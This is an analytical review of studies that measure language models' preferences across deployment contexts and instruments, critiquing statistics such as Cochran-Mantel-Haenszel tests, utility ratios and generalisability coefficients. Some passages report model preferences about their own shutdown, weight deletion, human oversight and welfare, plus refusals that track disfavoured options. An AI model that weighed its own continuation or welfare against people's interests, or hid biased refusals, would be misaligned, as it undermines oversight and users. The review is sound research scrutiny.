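A typical prompt began "You are writing a news article" and presented two options. The model had to write the article and say which option it preferred. In other prompts, it had to write a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a vlog (a video diary). A fifth kind, called neutral, had no opening line, and the model had to write a comparison. The model could write up to 768 tokens before its final answer, and the instructions ruled out ties and refusals. The five models, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, made over 1.2 million choices in total.

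In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries. Four questions were subjective, such as which country has better vibes or cooler people, and two were factual, asking which is more democratic and which has the higher life expectancy. Each model judged all 105 pairs of countries 20 times in each context, with the options in both orders each time. The main test used only the repeats in which the model named the same country in both orders, about 80% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 92% of repeats in the neutral context but 72% in Reddit posts, so writing for Reddit also made its choices depend more on the order of the options.

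The other experiment used 50 outcomes, most of them from Mazeika and colleagues, and fitted a separate Thurstonian utility scale to each model's choices in each context.

### Comparing two contexts pair by pair

Trhlik and colleagues used the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test to check whether two contexts produce different country preferences. The test compares the results for each pair of countries across the two contexts, so a country that wins easily in both doesn't count as a difference.

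Suppose Brazil beats France in 12 of 20 neutral comparisons and in 17 of 20 vlog scripts. If the context made no difference, we would expect the 29 wins to divide evenly, with 14.5 in the vlog. The vlog therefore has 2.5 more than expected. The test adds up these differences over all the pairs and compares the total with how much it would vary by chance:

CMH = (Σ(observed − expected))² / Σ variance

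Brazil and France alone give 2.5²/2.04 = 3.1, which is not significant (p = 0.08). A second pair with the same result would raise the statistic to 5²/4.09 = 6.1, which is significant (p = 0.01), so small shifts can add up to a clear result.

The shifts add up only if they have the same sign, and the sign depends on which country in a pair the researcher lists first. Suppose the researcher lists countries alphabetically, and the vlog helps Brazil and Peru equally against France. Brazil comes before France but Peru comes after it, so the two shifts cancel and the test statistic is zero, even though the vlog helped a South American country both times. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that the context had no effect.

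A single pair can also make the test significant. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers about life expectancy differed significantly in six of the ten comparisons between contexts. But according to the appendix, the winner varied for only one of the 105 pairs, Saudi Arabia and the United States, whose life expectancies are close.

Across the five models and six questions, 37% of the 300 tests were significant (40% for subjective questions and 31% for factual ones). The researchers repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B with a reworded prompt and at five other temperatures to compare the effect of context with that of smaller changes to the prompt.

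| What changed for Llama-3.3-70B | Significant tests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| Wording | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% |

At the 5% level, about 5% of tests would be significant by chance, so this test shows no effect of temperature. Three or more significant results in 30 tests would also occur by chance about a fifth of the time. A second test does find an effect of wording. It compares a country's 20 ranks in one condition with its 20 ranks in another, and corrects for the number of tests. By that measure, rewording shifted 8.9% of ranks and changing the context shifted 35.6%.

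This is good evidence that context mattered more than this particular rewording. But the researchers tried only one rewording, and it was mild, with changes such as "producing" for "writing". Other studies have found much larger effects of wording, so the result doesn't show that context always matters more than wording.

Trhlik and colleagues also re-examined a claim by Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026), who concluded from an audit of GPT-4o-mini that ChatGPT favours the Global North, the world's richer countries. Trhlik's team measured this gap as the average rank of eight southern countries minus the average rank of seven northern ones, which gives a maximum of 7.5. On the subjective questions, Llama-3.3-70B's gap was 2.68 in the neutral context and 0.67 in the vlog. All five models favoured the North more than their own average in the neutral context and less in the vlog. An audit that used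 only neutral prompts would therefore overstate these models' bias towards the North across the five tasks.

### What an overall rank correlation hides

The rankings of the 50 outcomes had an average Spearman correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Both figures can be true because Spearman's correlation measures changes in rank relative to the length of the list. With 50 items, a correlation of 0.96 allows a typical (root-mean-square) change of about four places.

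Suppose a model ranks 50 outcomes in ten groups of five, from dreadful to wonderful. In a new context it keeps the groups in order but reverses the five outcomes inside each one. The movements within a group are 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4 places, so the sum of squares is 40 per group and 400 overall:

ρ = 1 − 6 × 400 / (50 × 2,499) = 0.98

The correlation is 0.98, although 80% of the outcomes have moved and the order inside every group is reversed. A reader can rely on that figure to judge whether a model prefers peace to nuclear war, but not whether it would save a life in South Asia before one in Europe.

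The 60.8% figure is also biased, because an outcome counts as changed if it moved significantly between any two of the five contexts, which make ten pairs. In an average pair, only 21.9% of outcomes moved significantly.

A correlation calculated within each domain shows more local change. The 14 outcomes about human life are one death averted and one healthy year of life added, in each of seven world regions. For these outcomes, the correlation averaged 0.88 across models and pairs of contexts, and it fell to 0.42 in Qwen's worst pair. A model that always ranked averting a death above adding a year of life, but had no preference between regions, would order the regions at random, and its correlation would average 0.75. Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.80, are close to this. Their instability may come from near-ties between regions rather than from preferences that conflict between contexts. Claude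 Sonnet 4.6, at 0.98, kept almost the same order in every context.

The paper says that instability is concentrated in human life and self-preservation, but its tables don't support this for self-preservation. Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen ranked the four self-preservation outcomes the same way in every context. In the overall ranking, 22% of the shifts in those outcomes were significant, the same as the average for all domains. Animal welfare had the highest share, at 34%.

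Counting significant results can also mislead when comparing models.

| Model | Significant country tests | Significant shifts in outcomes | Average movement of outcomes (places) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 of 60 | 12.0% | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22 of 60 | 17.4% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 21 of 60 | 29.4% | 3.0 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 of 60 | 17.6% | 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 of 60 | 33.0% | 2.6 |

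Claude Sonnet 4.6's and Llama-3.1-8B's outcomes moved about equally far, although Trhlik and colleagues conclude that Claude is the most sensitive to context and Llama the least. More of Llama's movement may be noise, which would make its true sensitivity lower, but the number of significant tests depends on how precise a model's answers are as well as on how much they shift. For example, when Llama-3.3-70B had to answer without writing anything first, its significant country tests rose from 22 to 41, even though its North–South gap varied less between contexts (by 1.34 places instead of 2.0).

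Ranks can also exaggerate a change. In a side experiment, nine models wrote essays, posts and scripts on 100 topics, and software scored the texts for emotion and personality. The order of the models changed considerably between contexts. But the typical score was only 0.3 percentage points from a reference text's, so very small differences were enough to reorder the models.

### Ratios of utilities

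Trhlik and colleagues found that exchange rates between outcomes vary 2.47-fold across contexts. For each pair of outcomes, they divided one utility by the other, ignored any minus sign, and compared the largest of the five results with the smallest. The median pair had a spread of 1.69 for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 2.47 is the average of the five models' medians.

A ratio of utilities needs a zero point, which a Thurstonian scale doesn't have, so the researchers set the utility of "no change" to zero in every context. The ratio is then unstable for any outcome that a model values about as much as no change. Suppose outcome A has a utility of 1, outcome B has a utility of 0.10 in one context and 0.05 in another, and all standard deviations are 1. The ratio of A's utility to B's doubles from 10 to 20, but the probability that B is preferred to "no change" falls only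 from 52.8% to 51.4%. Near-zero utilities probably explain the extreme cases, such as the 5% of Mistral's pairs with a spread above 155.

The zero point, "no change", can also move. The paper notes that Mistral strongly disliked "no change" when writing for Reddit. If "no change" falls by 1 relative to everything else, utilities of 2 and 1 become 3 and 2, and their ratio drops from 2 to 1.5, although the model's preferences among the other outcomes are the same. The calculation also ignores minus signs, so an outcome's utility can move from 0.5 to −0.5, from good to bad, without changing any ratio.

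Even a stable ratio wouldn't be an exchange rate in the usual sense. The abstract describes the rates as, for example, how many lives in one region equal one in another, but the number of lives never varies across the outcomes. Suppose one unit of a good has a utility of 1, N units have a utility of 1 + 0.5 ln N, and another outcome has a utility of 2. The ratio of that outcome's utility to one unit's is 2, but it would take about 7.4 units to match the outcome. One caption on the website for *LLMs Contain Multitudes* gives a different formula, the exponential of the difference between the two utilities, which doesn't depend on the zero point.

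Noise also raises the spread, because the largest of five noisy numbers is always at least as big as the smallest. If the true ratio is the same in every context and the logarithm of each estimate has an independent normal error with standard deviation s, the median spread is about e^(2.26s). This is 1.25 when s is 0.1, 1.57 when s is 0.2 and 2.47 when s is 0.4. An error of roughly 40% in each ratio would therefore be enough to produce the published figure even if context had no effect.

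The real error is probably smaller for most pairs. Each outcome received 980 votes in each context, enough to estimate its utility to within about 0.1 if all standard deviations are 1. That would give a spread of around 1.3 for outcomes with utilities of 1 and 2, though the spread could easily exceed 2.47 for outcomes closer to zero. The paper's checks on wording and temperature cover only the country questions, and it doesn't report how much the ratios would vary from noise alone. Anyone could estimate that variation from the published votes by drawing five random samples from a single context and treating them as five contexts.

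When Qwen answered without writing anything first, its median spread was 1.36, compared with 2.33 when it wrote a text, so the floor without writing is at most about 1.36. (The paper's table compares 1.36 with 2.47, the average for all five models.) The floor may be higher with writing, because each new text adds randomness to the choice. We therefore can't tell how much of the fall from 2.33 to 1.36 came from less noise and how much from a weaker effect of context.

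Comparisons that use only the order of outcomes avoid the zero-point problem. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote school essays, it ranked preventing an AI from copying and modifying itself above preventing a death in six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in vlog scripts and for none in the other three contexts. This is better evidence of a changed trade-off than any of the ratios. Repeating the comparison with different numbers of lives would show how large the change is.

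### Anthropic's own tests

Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a similar contrast between wording and framing. The model chose between pairs drawn from 3,600 tasks and, in the standard version, carried out the one it preferred. Anthropic then changed the framing, for example by saying that other AI agents would do the leftover tasks, or by asking which task seemed most enjoyable. Correlations between the resulting ratings were 0.73 to 0.89.

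The exception was a framing that asked which task was most helpful, which correlated at only 0.48 with the standard version. This is reassuring, because that is a different question, and a model that merely repeated one ranking would have scored much higher. The other correlations are harder to interpret without knowing how well two runs of the same framing agree. If two such runs correlated at 0.9, a correlation of 0.73 between framings would imply an underlying correlation of 0.81. The task set also includes requests to help with sabotage and harassment, which the model ranked near the bottom. If they stay there in every framing, they will raise the overall correlation even if ordinary tasks change order.

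In a second test, the model chose between having Anthropic adopt a measure for the model's welfare and being helpful in a minor way, such as saving a user a few hours. How often it chose the welfare measure depended heavily on the framing.

| Framing | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 59% | 47% | 40% |
| "We are on the Anthropic model welfare team" | 83% | 80% | 45% |
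| Note that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare | 91% | 90% | 57% |

(The system card gives both 83% and 91% for Mythos Preview's second framing. The figures for the other two models suggest that 83% is correct and that one sentence swaps the two.)

Anthropic also asked each question 30 times with different wordings and option orders, and Mythos Preview departed from its majority answer only 8% of the time. That figure alone overstates how stable the preference is, because mentioning the welfare team moved it by 24 percentage points. As Anthropic points out, the order of the models was the same in every framing, but Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank from 12 points to 3 and then to 1, so a claim about how much the two models differ would depend on the framing.

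Anthropic's other evidence comes from ordinary conversations. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) identified 3,307 values that Claude expressed to users, some of which were consistent across contexts while others varied. A July 2026 follow-up, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, grouped these into 339 values and used Claude to label them in 309,815 conversations with Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in 20 languages. It summarised the labels on four axes, such as warmth against rigour. After controlling for the task, the topic and the user's own values, the responses leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards rigour in English and Russian.

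With so many conversations, even very small differences are detectable. On the axis from deference to caution, Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 standard deviations towards caution and Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 towards deference. If scores on the axis are roughly normal, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than one with Sonnet 4.6 about 61% of the time. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* stresses another limit, that the four axes capture only about 15% of the variation left after the controls. Two models that score the same on all four could still differ in many values.

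Unlike the experiments, this study has real users, but it measures the values that appear in replies and doesn't make the model choose between them. A warmer reply in Hindi could reflect a different priority or the same priority expressed through different manners. Anthropic does not settle what causes the differences or how many are desirable.

### Whether the neutral prompt is a baseline

Trhlik and colleagues argue that a neutral prompt is itself a context. They point out that models responded to it with formal, heavily hedged prose, using a vocabulary very close to that of the news articles. It was also the second most unusual context in the utility experiment, after Reddit.

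This is persuasive for the prompt they used, but that prompt still asked the model to "write a comparison", which is a writing task. The paper treats it as equivalent to the bare question that Mazeika and colleagues asked, but the two are different. A bare question with a one-letter answer might be closer to the average of the other contexts or further from it, but it would still be a specific context, much like an exam or a survey.

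A neutral prompt is still a useful baseline, as long as nobody treats its results as the true preference and other contexts as distortions. The right context depends on the purpose. For an editor who uses a model to draft news articles, the choices the model makes in those articles matter most. Someone who wants a single figure could average over contexts, weighted by how often people use the model in each, though the average might not describe the model's behaviour in any of them.

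### The writer and the audience

A model writing a Reddit post may choose what Reddit users would like, or what makes the better post. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked being in debt and a US housing market crash higher when it wrote for Reddit. It may have valued them more, or it may have been imitating a site where provocative opinions do well. The Reddit prompt also asked for a post "arguing your position", while the school prompt asked for an analysis. Preferences are hardest to interpret in a vlog script, because the model writes it in the first person for someone else to read out, so "I prefer Brazil" could be the vlogger's opinion.

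The researchers accept that they cannot separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects, but they add that their claim about context holds whatever the cause. That is right if the concern is bias in published articles, since readers see the same text either way. The distinction matters more for a claim about what the model itself prefers, because a model could write differently for each task without its preferences changing, just as a speechwriter can draft speeches for two rival politicians without changing her mind.

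In the reruns without any writing, Llama-3.3-70B still chose differently when told only that it was writing a Reddit post and had to answer immediately. Composing the post therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the model could still have been choosing on behalf of Reddit users. A better test would ask in every context both what the audience would prefer and what the model prefers. If the two answers always changed together, the model would probably be reporting the audience's preference. Another test would have the model write the post on an unrelated subject, then make its choice in a separate message not addressed to Reddit users.

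### Rules that depend on context

A preference that changes with context can still be stable if it changes the same way every time. Llama-3.3-70B's North–South gap is an example.

| Wording | Neutral | News | Reddit | School | Vlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.68 | 2.61 | 2.21 | 2.21 | 0.67 |
| Reworded | 2.41 | 2.75 | 2.21 | 2.21 | 1.00 |

The vlog stands out under both wordings, and the largest change in any column is 0.33. A model without any settled preference would not reproduce this pattern. If a preference is a pattern in choices, Llama-3.3-70B has a preference about countries that depends on the task, just as the switcher has one about trains.

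But the five rankings show only weak structure if each new task needs its own. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that different contexts draw on different values, which the models absorbed from different parts of their training text. That idea is useful for prediction only if it can be used to work out which tasks will produce similar rankings. If informal, first-person writing moves the models towards the Global South, for example, a podcast script should give rankings close to the vlog's, and a legal memo should not. If those predictions fail, the five rankings still accurately record what the models chose in those tasks, but they give little basis for predicting what the models would choose in a sixth.

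## How much of a measured preference comes from the instrument

Studies of model preferences often disagree, but they also use different models, outcomes and instruments, so readers can't tell what causes the disagreement. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, kept the models and outcomes the same and changed only the instrument. Hung concludes that 87.6% of the signal that distinguishes one model's preferences from another's depends on the instrument. The arithmetic is right, but the figure doesn't measure preferences that the models share.

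### Dividing a score among its sources

Hung used generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book. The theory divides the variation in a set of scores among its sources. *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) explains it with an invented writing test, in which students write essays on several topics and several raters mark every essay. A *facet* is a set of similar conditions, such as the topics or the raters.

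In Brennan's example, differences in the students' overall ability have a variance of 0.25. Another 0.15 comes from students doing better on some topics than others, 0.04 from raters ranking the students differently, and 0.12 from everything else that affects the ranking. With three topics and two raters, averaging reduces all of these except the first. The *generalisability coefficient* is the share of the variance in the average marks that reflects ability:

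0.25 / (0.25 + 0.15/3 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/6) = 0.74

This assumes that the examiner wants to know how the students would do on other topics. If the examiner will only use these three, being good at them is part of the ability being measured. The 0.15/3 then counts as signal instead of error, and the coefficient rises to 0.88 without any change in the marks.

### Fifteen outcomes and five instruments

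Hung's 15 outcomes concern how people treat a model. They include shutdown, the deletion of its weights (the numbers that make up the model), memory between conversations, repetitive work, criticism, human oversight and the freedom to leave a distressing conversation. In August 2026, eight models responded to all of them through five instruments:

- *Forced choice* asks which of two described states the model prefers, in the wording of Mazeika and colleagues, and fits a utility scale to the answers.
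- The *numerical ramp* offers points at a cost graded in numbers, as in *Beyond Mimicry*, and records the level at which the model gives up the points.
- The *verbal ramp* does the same with a cost graded in words, following a 2024 study by Keeling and colleagues.
- The *exchange rate* instrument asks directly how much of one outcome is worth a given amount of another.
- *Self-prediction* asks the model to predict a choice that it is about to make.

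Hung converted 11,400 answers into 3,000 possible scores, one for each combination of model, instrument, outcome and repeat (8 × 5 × 15 × 5). Each score is based on only a few answers (four or five on the ramps).

Utilities, switching points and exchange rates have different units, so Hung rescaled each model's scores on each instrument to the same average and spread. This removes any overall difference between models, such as one model accepting every outcome more readily than another.

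### Where the 87.6% comes from

The method needs a score in every cell, and only five models had a complete set: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The variance of their scores divides into five parts.

| Source | Variance | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.1883 | The ordering that all models share on all instruments |
| Instrument and outcome | 0.3124 | Changes in the shared ordering from one instrument to another |
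| Model and outcome | 0.0279 | A model's own departures from the shared ordering that persist across instruments |
| Model, instrument and outcome | 0.1963 | A model's own departures that change with the instrument |
| Residual | 0.3279 | Differences between repeats |

The headline figure uses only the two parts that concern a model's own departures:

0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 0.876

Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size to find the noise floor. In each simulation, a single set of utilities for each model determined its answers on all five instruments. The share averaged 0.278, exceeded 0.365 in only 5% of the simulations, and never went above 0.442, so noise alone can't explain the real result.

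The result also doesn't depend on any one part of the data. The share stayed between 0.777 and 0.934 when Hung recalculated it without any one instrument, any one model, or four outcomes whose verbal ramp grades something other than intensity, such as probability or delay. A standard 95% interval based on the published components runs from about 0.73 to 0.99.

### More instruments or more repeats

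The same components show how reliably a study can measure a model's own departures from the shared ordering. With five instruments and five repeats, the coefficient is

0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.348

With one instrument and one repeat, nothing averages out:

0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963 + 0.3279) = 0.051

For the same number of scores, adding instruments helps more than adding repeats, because it reduces both the residual and the 0.1963, while adding repeats reduces only the residual.

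| Instruments | Repeats | Scores per outcome | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 0.35 |
| 25 | 1 | 25 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 0.52 |

Even with unlimited repeats, the figure can't exceed 0.0279/(0.0279 + 0.1963) = 0.124 for one instrument or 0.42 for five. Hung applies the 0.051 to published single-instrument studies, but many of those collected 20 or 50 answers to each question. The limit of 0.124 is fairer for those studies, but it is still very low.

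Researchers conventionally want a reliability of 0.80 before they use a measurement to decide an individual case. At five repeats, the number of instruments n that would achieve this satisfies

0.0279 / (0.0279 + (0.1963 + 0.3279/5)/n) = 0.80

which gives n = 37.5, or 38 instruments. This estimate is much less certain than the 87.6%, because it depends on dividing by the small and poorly measured 0.0279. The 95% interval runs from about 15 instruments to more than 500.

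Consistent answers to one instrument can hide how much a measured preference depends on that instrument. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a guide to using language models as raters, points out that agreement between repeated runs of one prompt on one model generalises only to that prompt and model. In Hung's data, five repeats on one instrument have a reliability of 0.77 for conclusions about that instrument alone, but 0.10 for conclusions about what other instruments would show.

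Asking for an answer in a different format can change a model's score on a questionnaire. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) gave Claude Opus 4 a 42-item questionnaire on wellbeing, scored from 42 to 294. Over 20 runs, the model averaged 178, with a standard deviation of about 5. When the prompt also asked for the answer inside a code block, the average rose to 204 and the standard deviation stayed about the same, so either set of runs alone would have looked like a precise measurement.

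### The ordering that models share

If every model ranked shutdown last on every instrument, that agreement would add nothing to either number in the 87.6% calculation. The five models did agree substantially. The correlations between models ranged from 0.62 to 0.95 for their scores on the 15 outcomes, averaged over instruments and repeats.

Hung describes the 0.348 as the reliability of the ranking a model gives the 15 outcomes, but the formula leaves out the shared part of that ranking. For a model's complete ranking, the shared ordering belongs with the signal, and its changes between instruments belong with the error:

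(0.1883 + 0.0279) / (0.1883 + 0.0279 + (0.3124 + 0.1963)/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.65

On this measure, 11 instruments would be enough to reach 0.80, but one instrument with one repeat would still reach only 0.21. The lower figure, 0.348, is relevant for comparing two models' priorities, while 0.65 is the better figure for judging whether GPT-5.6 Sol would choose free time over repetitive work.

Wang and colleagues also found shared orderings among the 20 models they tested. For ten types of question, the median rank correlation between pairs of models was about 0.79. Explaining concepts ranked high, while recommending products and making ethical judgements ranked low. For nine sectors of work, the correlations were around 0.5 to 0.6, with professional and technical services ranked highest and real estate lowest.

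These results came from forced choices alone, so we don't know how much of the agreement would remain with a different instrument. In Hung's data, the part of the shared ordering that changes with the instrument (0.3124) is larger than the part that doesn't (0.1883). Twenty models can agree closely on one ordering with one instrument and still agree on a different ordering with another.

### Refusals and missing models

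The instrument also affects whether a model answers at all. Hung got usable answers to 92.3% of questions on the verbal ramp but only 71.9% on the exchange rate instrument, where 8.6% of replies were refusals. The rate of usable answers varied even more between models. Across all the instruments, GPT-5.6 Sol always gave a usable answer, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so 63.3% of the time and refused 18.4%.

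Tagliabue and Dung had similar trouble with their questionnaire, which most of the commercial models they tried refused to answer as much as 80–100% of the time. Claude Sonnet 3.7 normally answered it, but when the prompt asked for a flower emoji after every word, it refused so often that they had to discard the results. A model's refusal rate on one instrument is therefore a poor guide to its refusal rate on another.

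Hung dropped three models for missing scores. Hermes 3, a version of Llama 3.1 70B with different later training, was missing 30.4% of its scores, largely because its replies ran past the length limit. Claude was missing 10.4%, and it answered zero to every exchange rate question that Hung could score, which left no differences between outcomes to analyse. Llama 3.1 70B seems to have been missing only about five of its 375 scores, and Hung could probably have kept it by using statistical methods that tolerate gaps.

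Leaving out Claude could have made the models' own preferences look weaker. Its scores correlated at only 0.13 to 0.54 with those of the five remaining models, so its preferences may have been more distinctive than theirs, or its scores may just have been noisier. The same problem affects Hung's comparison of Hermes with Llama, whose scores correlated at only 0.05. That could mean that later training shapes preferences more than the original training does, but Hermes gave usable answers to only 37.1% of questions, so noise in its scores could also explain the low correlation.

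Gemini stayed in the analysis although 96% of its exchange rate answers were also zero. After rescaling, the remaining dozen or so answers determined its whole exchange rate profile. This can't explain the main result, because the instrument share was at least 0.813 whichever instrument Hung removed.

### Differences between outcomes

For each outcome, Hung also calculated a reliability, which measures how well five instruments and five repeats distinguish the models.

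| Outcome | Stable differences between models | Differences that change with the instrument | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.894 |
| Criticism | 0.048 | 0.023 | 0.769 |
| Properties of a successor model | 0.155 | 0.195 | 0.746 |
| Shutdown | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.305 |
| Running as parallel instances | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.255 |
| Memory between conversations | 0.000 | 0.188 | 0.000 |
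| Deletion of weights | 0.000 | 0.683 | 0.000 |

The freedom to leave a distressing conversation and reductions in computing power also scored zero. Some of these outcomes matter in practice because Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of retired models and interviewing each model before retiring it, and it already lets some Claude models end distressing conversations.

As Hung points out, a reliability of zero doesn't mean that models are indifferent. If every model strongly objected to losing its memory, there would be no differences between models to measure. For weight deletion, by contrast, the models differed a great deal on individual instruments, but not in a consistent direction. The reliability of 0.894 for human oversight means that some models consistently accept changes to oversight more readily than others, but it doesn't measure what any of them prefers.

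All these figures are rough because they come from only five models. The 95% interval for human oversight runs from about 0.60 to 0.99. An outcome with a true reliability of 0.5 would get an estimate of zero about a quarter of the time, so the four zeros are weak evidence that the instruments can't measure those outcomes.

### Families of instruments

Averaged over all eight models, forced choice and self-prediction gave almost identical results (r = 0.99), and the two ramps also agreed closely (r = 0.86). Forced choice correlated at 0.01 with the numerical ramp and −0.29 with the verbal ramp. Hung concludes that the orderings from different families are unrelated. This is a little too strong, because a correlation of 0.01 over 15 outcomes has a 95% interval from about −0.50 to 0.52. The data do rule out agreement as close as that within each family.

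An error in the verbal ramp could explain the negative correlation. Hung wrote new wording for the favourable end of its scale and accepts that it may be reversed. But if the whole instrument were reversed, correcting it would change its correlation with the numerical ramp from 0.86 to −0.86. A reversal that affected only a few outcomes, or both ramps, remains possible.

The families also affect how to interpret the 12.4% of the signal that appears to persist when the instrument changes. That figure is based on an average covariance of 0.0279 over the ten possible pairs of instruments. If the two pairs of similar instruments each had a covariance of 0.14, they would account for all of it, and measurements of the models' own preferences would show no agreement across families. Hung's correlations between instruments use scores averaged over models, so they can't show whether this is the case.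 The estimate of 38 instruments also assumes a varied set, so 38 rewordings of a forced choice would not be enough.

Hung held the deployment context and the wording constant, so the 87.6% doesn't include their effects. We also can't compare it with the 2.47-fold spread in exchange rates between contexts, because that spread is a ratio, not a share of variance.

### Convergent validity

Two similar instruments can agree because they share the same flaw. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) therefore distinguishes reliability, which is agreement between very similar methods, from validity, which requires agreement between very different ones (*convergent validity*). The 0.99 correlation between forced choice and self-prediction is evidence of reliability only, since the model answers nearly the same question in both.

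Campbell and Fiske cite a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive. The ratings of different traits correlated with each other at 0.63 to 0.78. A word-association test also measured the four traits, but its scores correlated with the ratings of the same trait at only 0.10 to 0.16. The ratings seem to have reflected how much the children liked each other, or some other effect of the rating method, more than the separate traits.

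Low agreement is harder to interpret than high agreement, because the methods may be measuring different things. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) reports on 186 pupils who did science experiments, such as finding out which paper towel absorbs the most water. Results from observers, the pupils' notebooks, computer simulations and short written questions did not converge. Shavelson and colleagues treat variation between similar tasks as measurement error but variation between methods as a lack of convergent validity. Handling equipment and answering written questions may take different skills, so the disagreement does not show that the pupils had no knowledge of science.

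The same can happen with preferences, even if a model has one fixed utility scale. Suppose shutdown has a utility of −10 and a day of very repetitive work has a utility of −2. If forced to choose between them, the model takes the repetitive work. On a ramp, each step might add either a 1% chance of shutdown, which lowers expected utility by 0.1, or a tenth of a day of repetitive work, which lowers it by 0.2. If the points on offer are worth 0.8, the model gives them up at step 8 of the shutdown ramp and step 4 of the repetitive-work ramp. The ramps make shutdown look more acceptable than repetitive work because each shutdown step lowers utility by less.

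If this affected all models alike, it would change the shared ordering but not the 87.6%. But models may interpret an instrument differently. As in *Beyond Mimicry*, one model may follow the ramps' instruction to maximise points whatever the consequences, while another weighs the consequences against the points. The ramps would then measure instruction-following in the first model and preferences in the second, and the difference would count towards the 87.6%. To test this, a researcher could remove the instruction and see whether the ramp results move closer to the forced choices.

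All five of Hung's instruments are written questions. Hung also planned a behavioural task but did not build it. Tagliabue and Dung compared two very different methods. They asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about, then let each model explore four virtual rooms of letters. One room had letters on the model's stated interests, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism.

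A model with no favourite would read about 25% of its letters in each room. Over ten sessions per model, letters on the model's stated interests made up 55% of those read by Claude Sonnet 4 and 42% of those read by Claude Opus 4, but only 26% of those read by Claude Sonnet 3.7. When the favourite room cost 20 coins to enter and the criticism room cost 2, Opus 4 still chose its favourite topics 36% of the time, while Sonnet 4's share fell to 28%. The coins had no stated use, so it is hard to say how much the models gave up by spending them.

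Tagliabue and Dung argue that when independent measures agree across many conditions, the best explanation is that they measure the same thing. For Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, the agreement suggests that their stated interests are more than a habit of answering one kind of question. It doesn't show what produces those interests, because a model trained to present itself as philosophical might say it likes philosophy and also choose letters about it. For Sonnet 3.7, the stated interests, the room choices or both could be poor measures, or the model may have no strong preference among these topics.

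Agreement would be more convincing if it were specific to each model. Campbell and Fiske also require *discriminant validity*: a measure should not agree too closely with measures of something else. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 both said they were interested in consciousness, while Sonnet 3.7 more often mentioned AI and creativity. If Opus 4 favored letters written for Sonnet 3.7 just as much, its choice of room would do little to confirm its own stated interests.

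## Whether measured preferences show up in behaviour and inside the model

Tagliabue and Dung used virtual rooms to test whether models act on the interests they state. A measure that passes such a test has *predictive validity*, meaning that a preference measured in one setting predicts what the model does in another. The later test should take place in a separate session, with no instruction to act on earlier answers.

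In recent tests, measured preferences predicted models' advice well but barely predicted the quality of their work. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found that the traits models reported on personality questionnaires did not reliably predict their behaviour in tasks. Giving a model a persona changed its self-reports as intended but had little or inconsistent effect on its behaviour.

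### Advice, refusals and test scores

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five models for the UK AI Security Institute. They don't name the models or the two companies that made them, so the results are hard to repeat. They chose 72 entities that could receive donations and asked each model five times which it preferred in each of the 2,556 possible pairs. In separate queries, each model ranked 36 of the entities in a single list. Rankings from the two methods correlated at 0.91 to 0.92, depending on the model.

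The researchers then posed as a user asking which of two entities to donate to. The models' advice correlated with their own preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided $100,000 among 36 entities, their allocations correlated with their preferences at 0.80 to 0.91.

The advice about pairs agreed with the pairwise preferences more closely than the two preference rankings agreed with each other, so some of the agreement may come from the shared format. The model's beliefs could also explain the agreement. If a model thinks one charity does more good per dollar, it will probably name that charity both when asked which it prefers and when asked where to donate, as a user would want. To separate belief from preference, a researcher could ask the model how much good each entity does, then check whether preference still predicts advice among entities it rates equally.

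The researchers also repeated the donation questions without the wording they had used to discourage refusals, resubmitting each one up to 100 times until the model answered. Entities that a model liked less needed more attempts, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Three models called the donation a personal decision in 51% to 61% of their refusals about the least-preferred quarter of entities, compared with 96% to 99% for the most-preferred quarter. A user who sees only one refusal cannot notice this pattern. Controversy could be a common cause, making an entity both rank low and trigger refusals.

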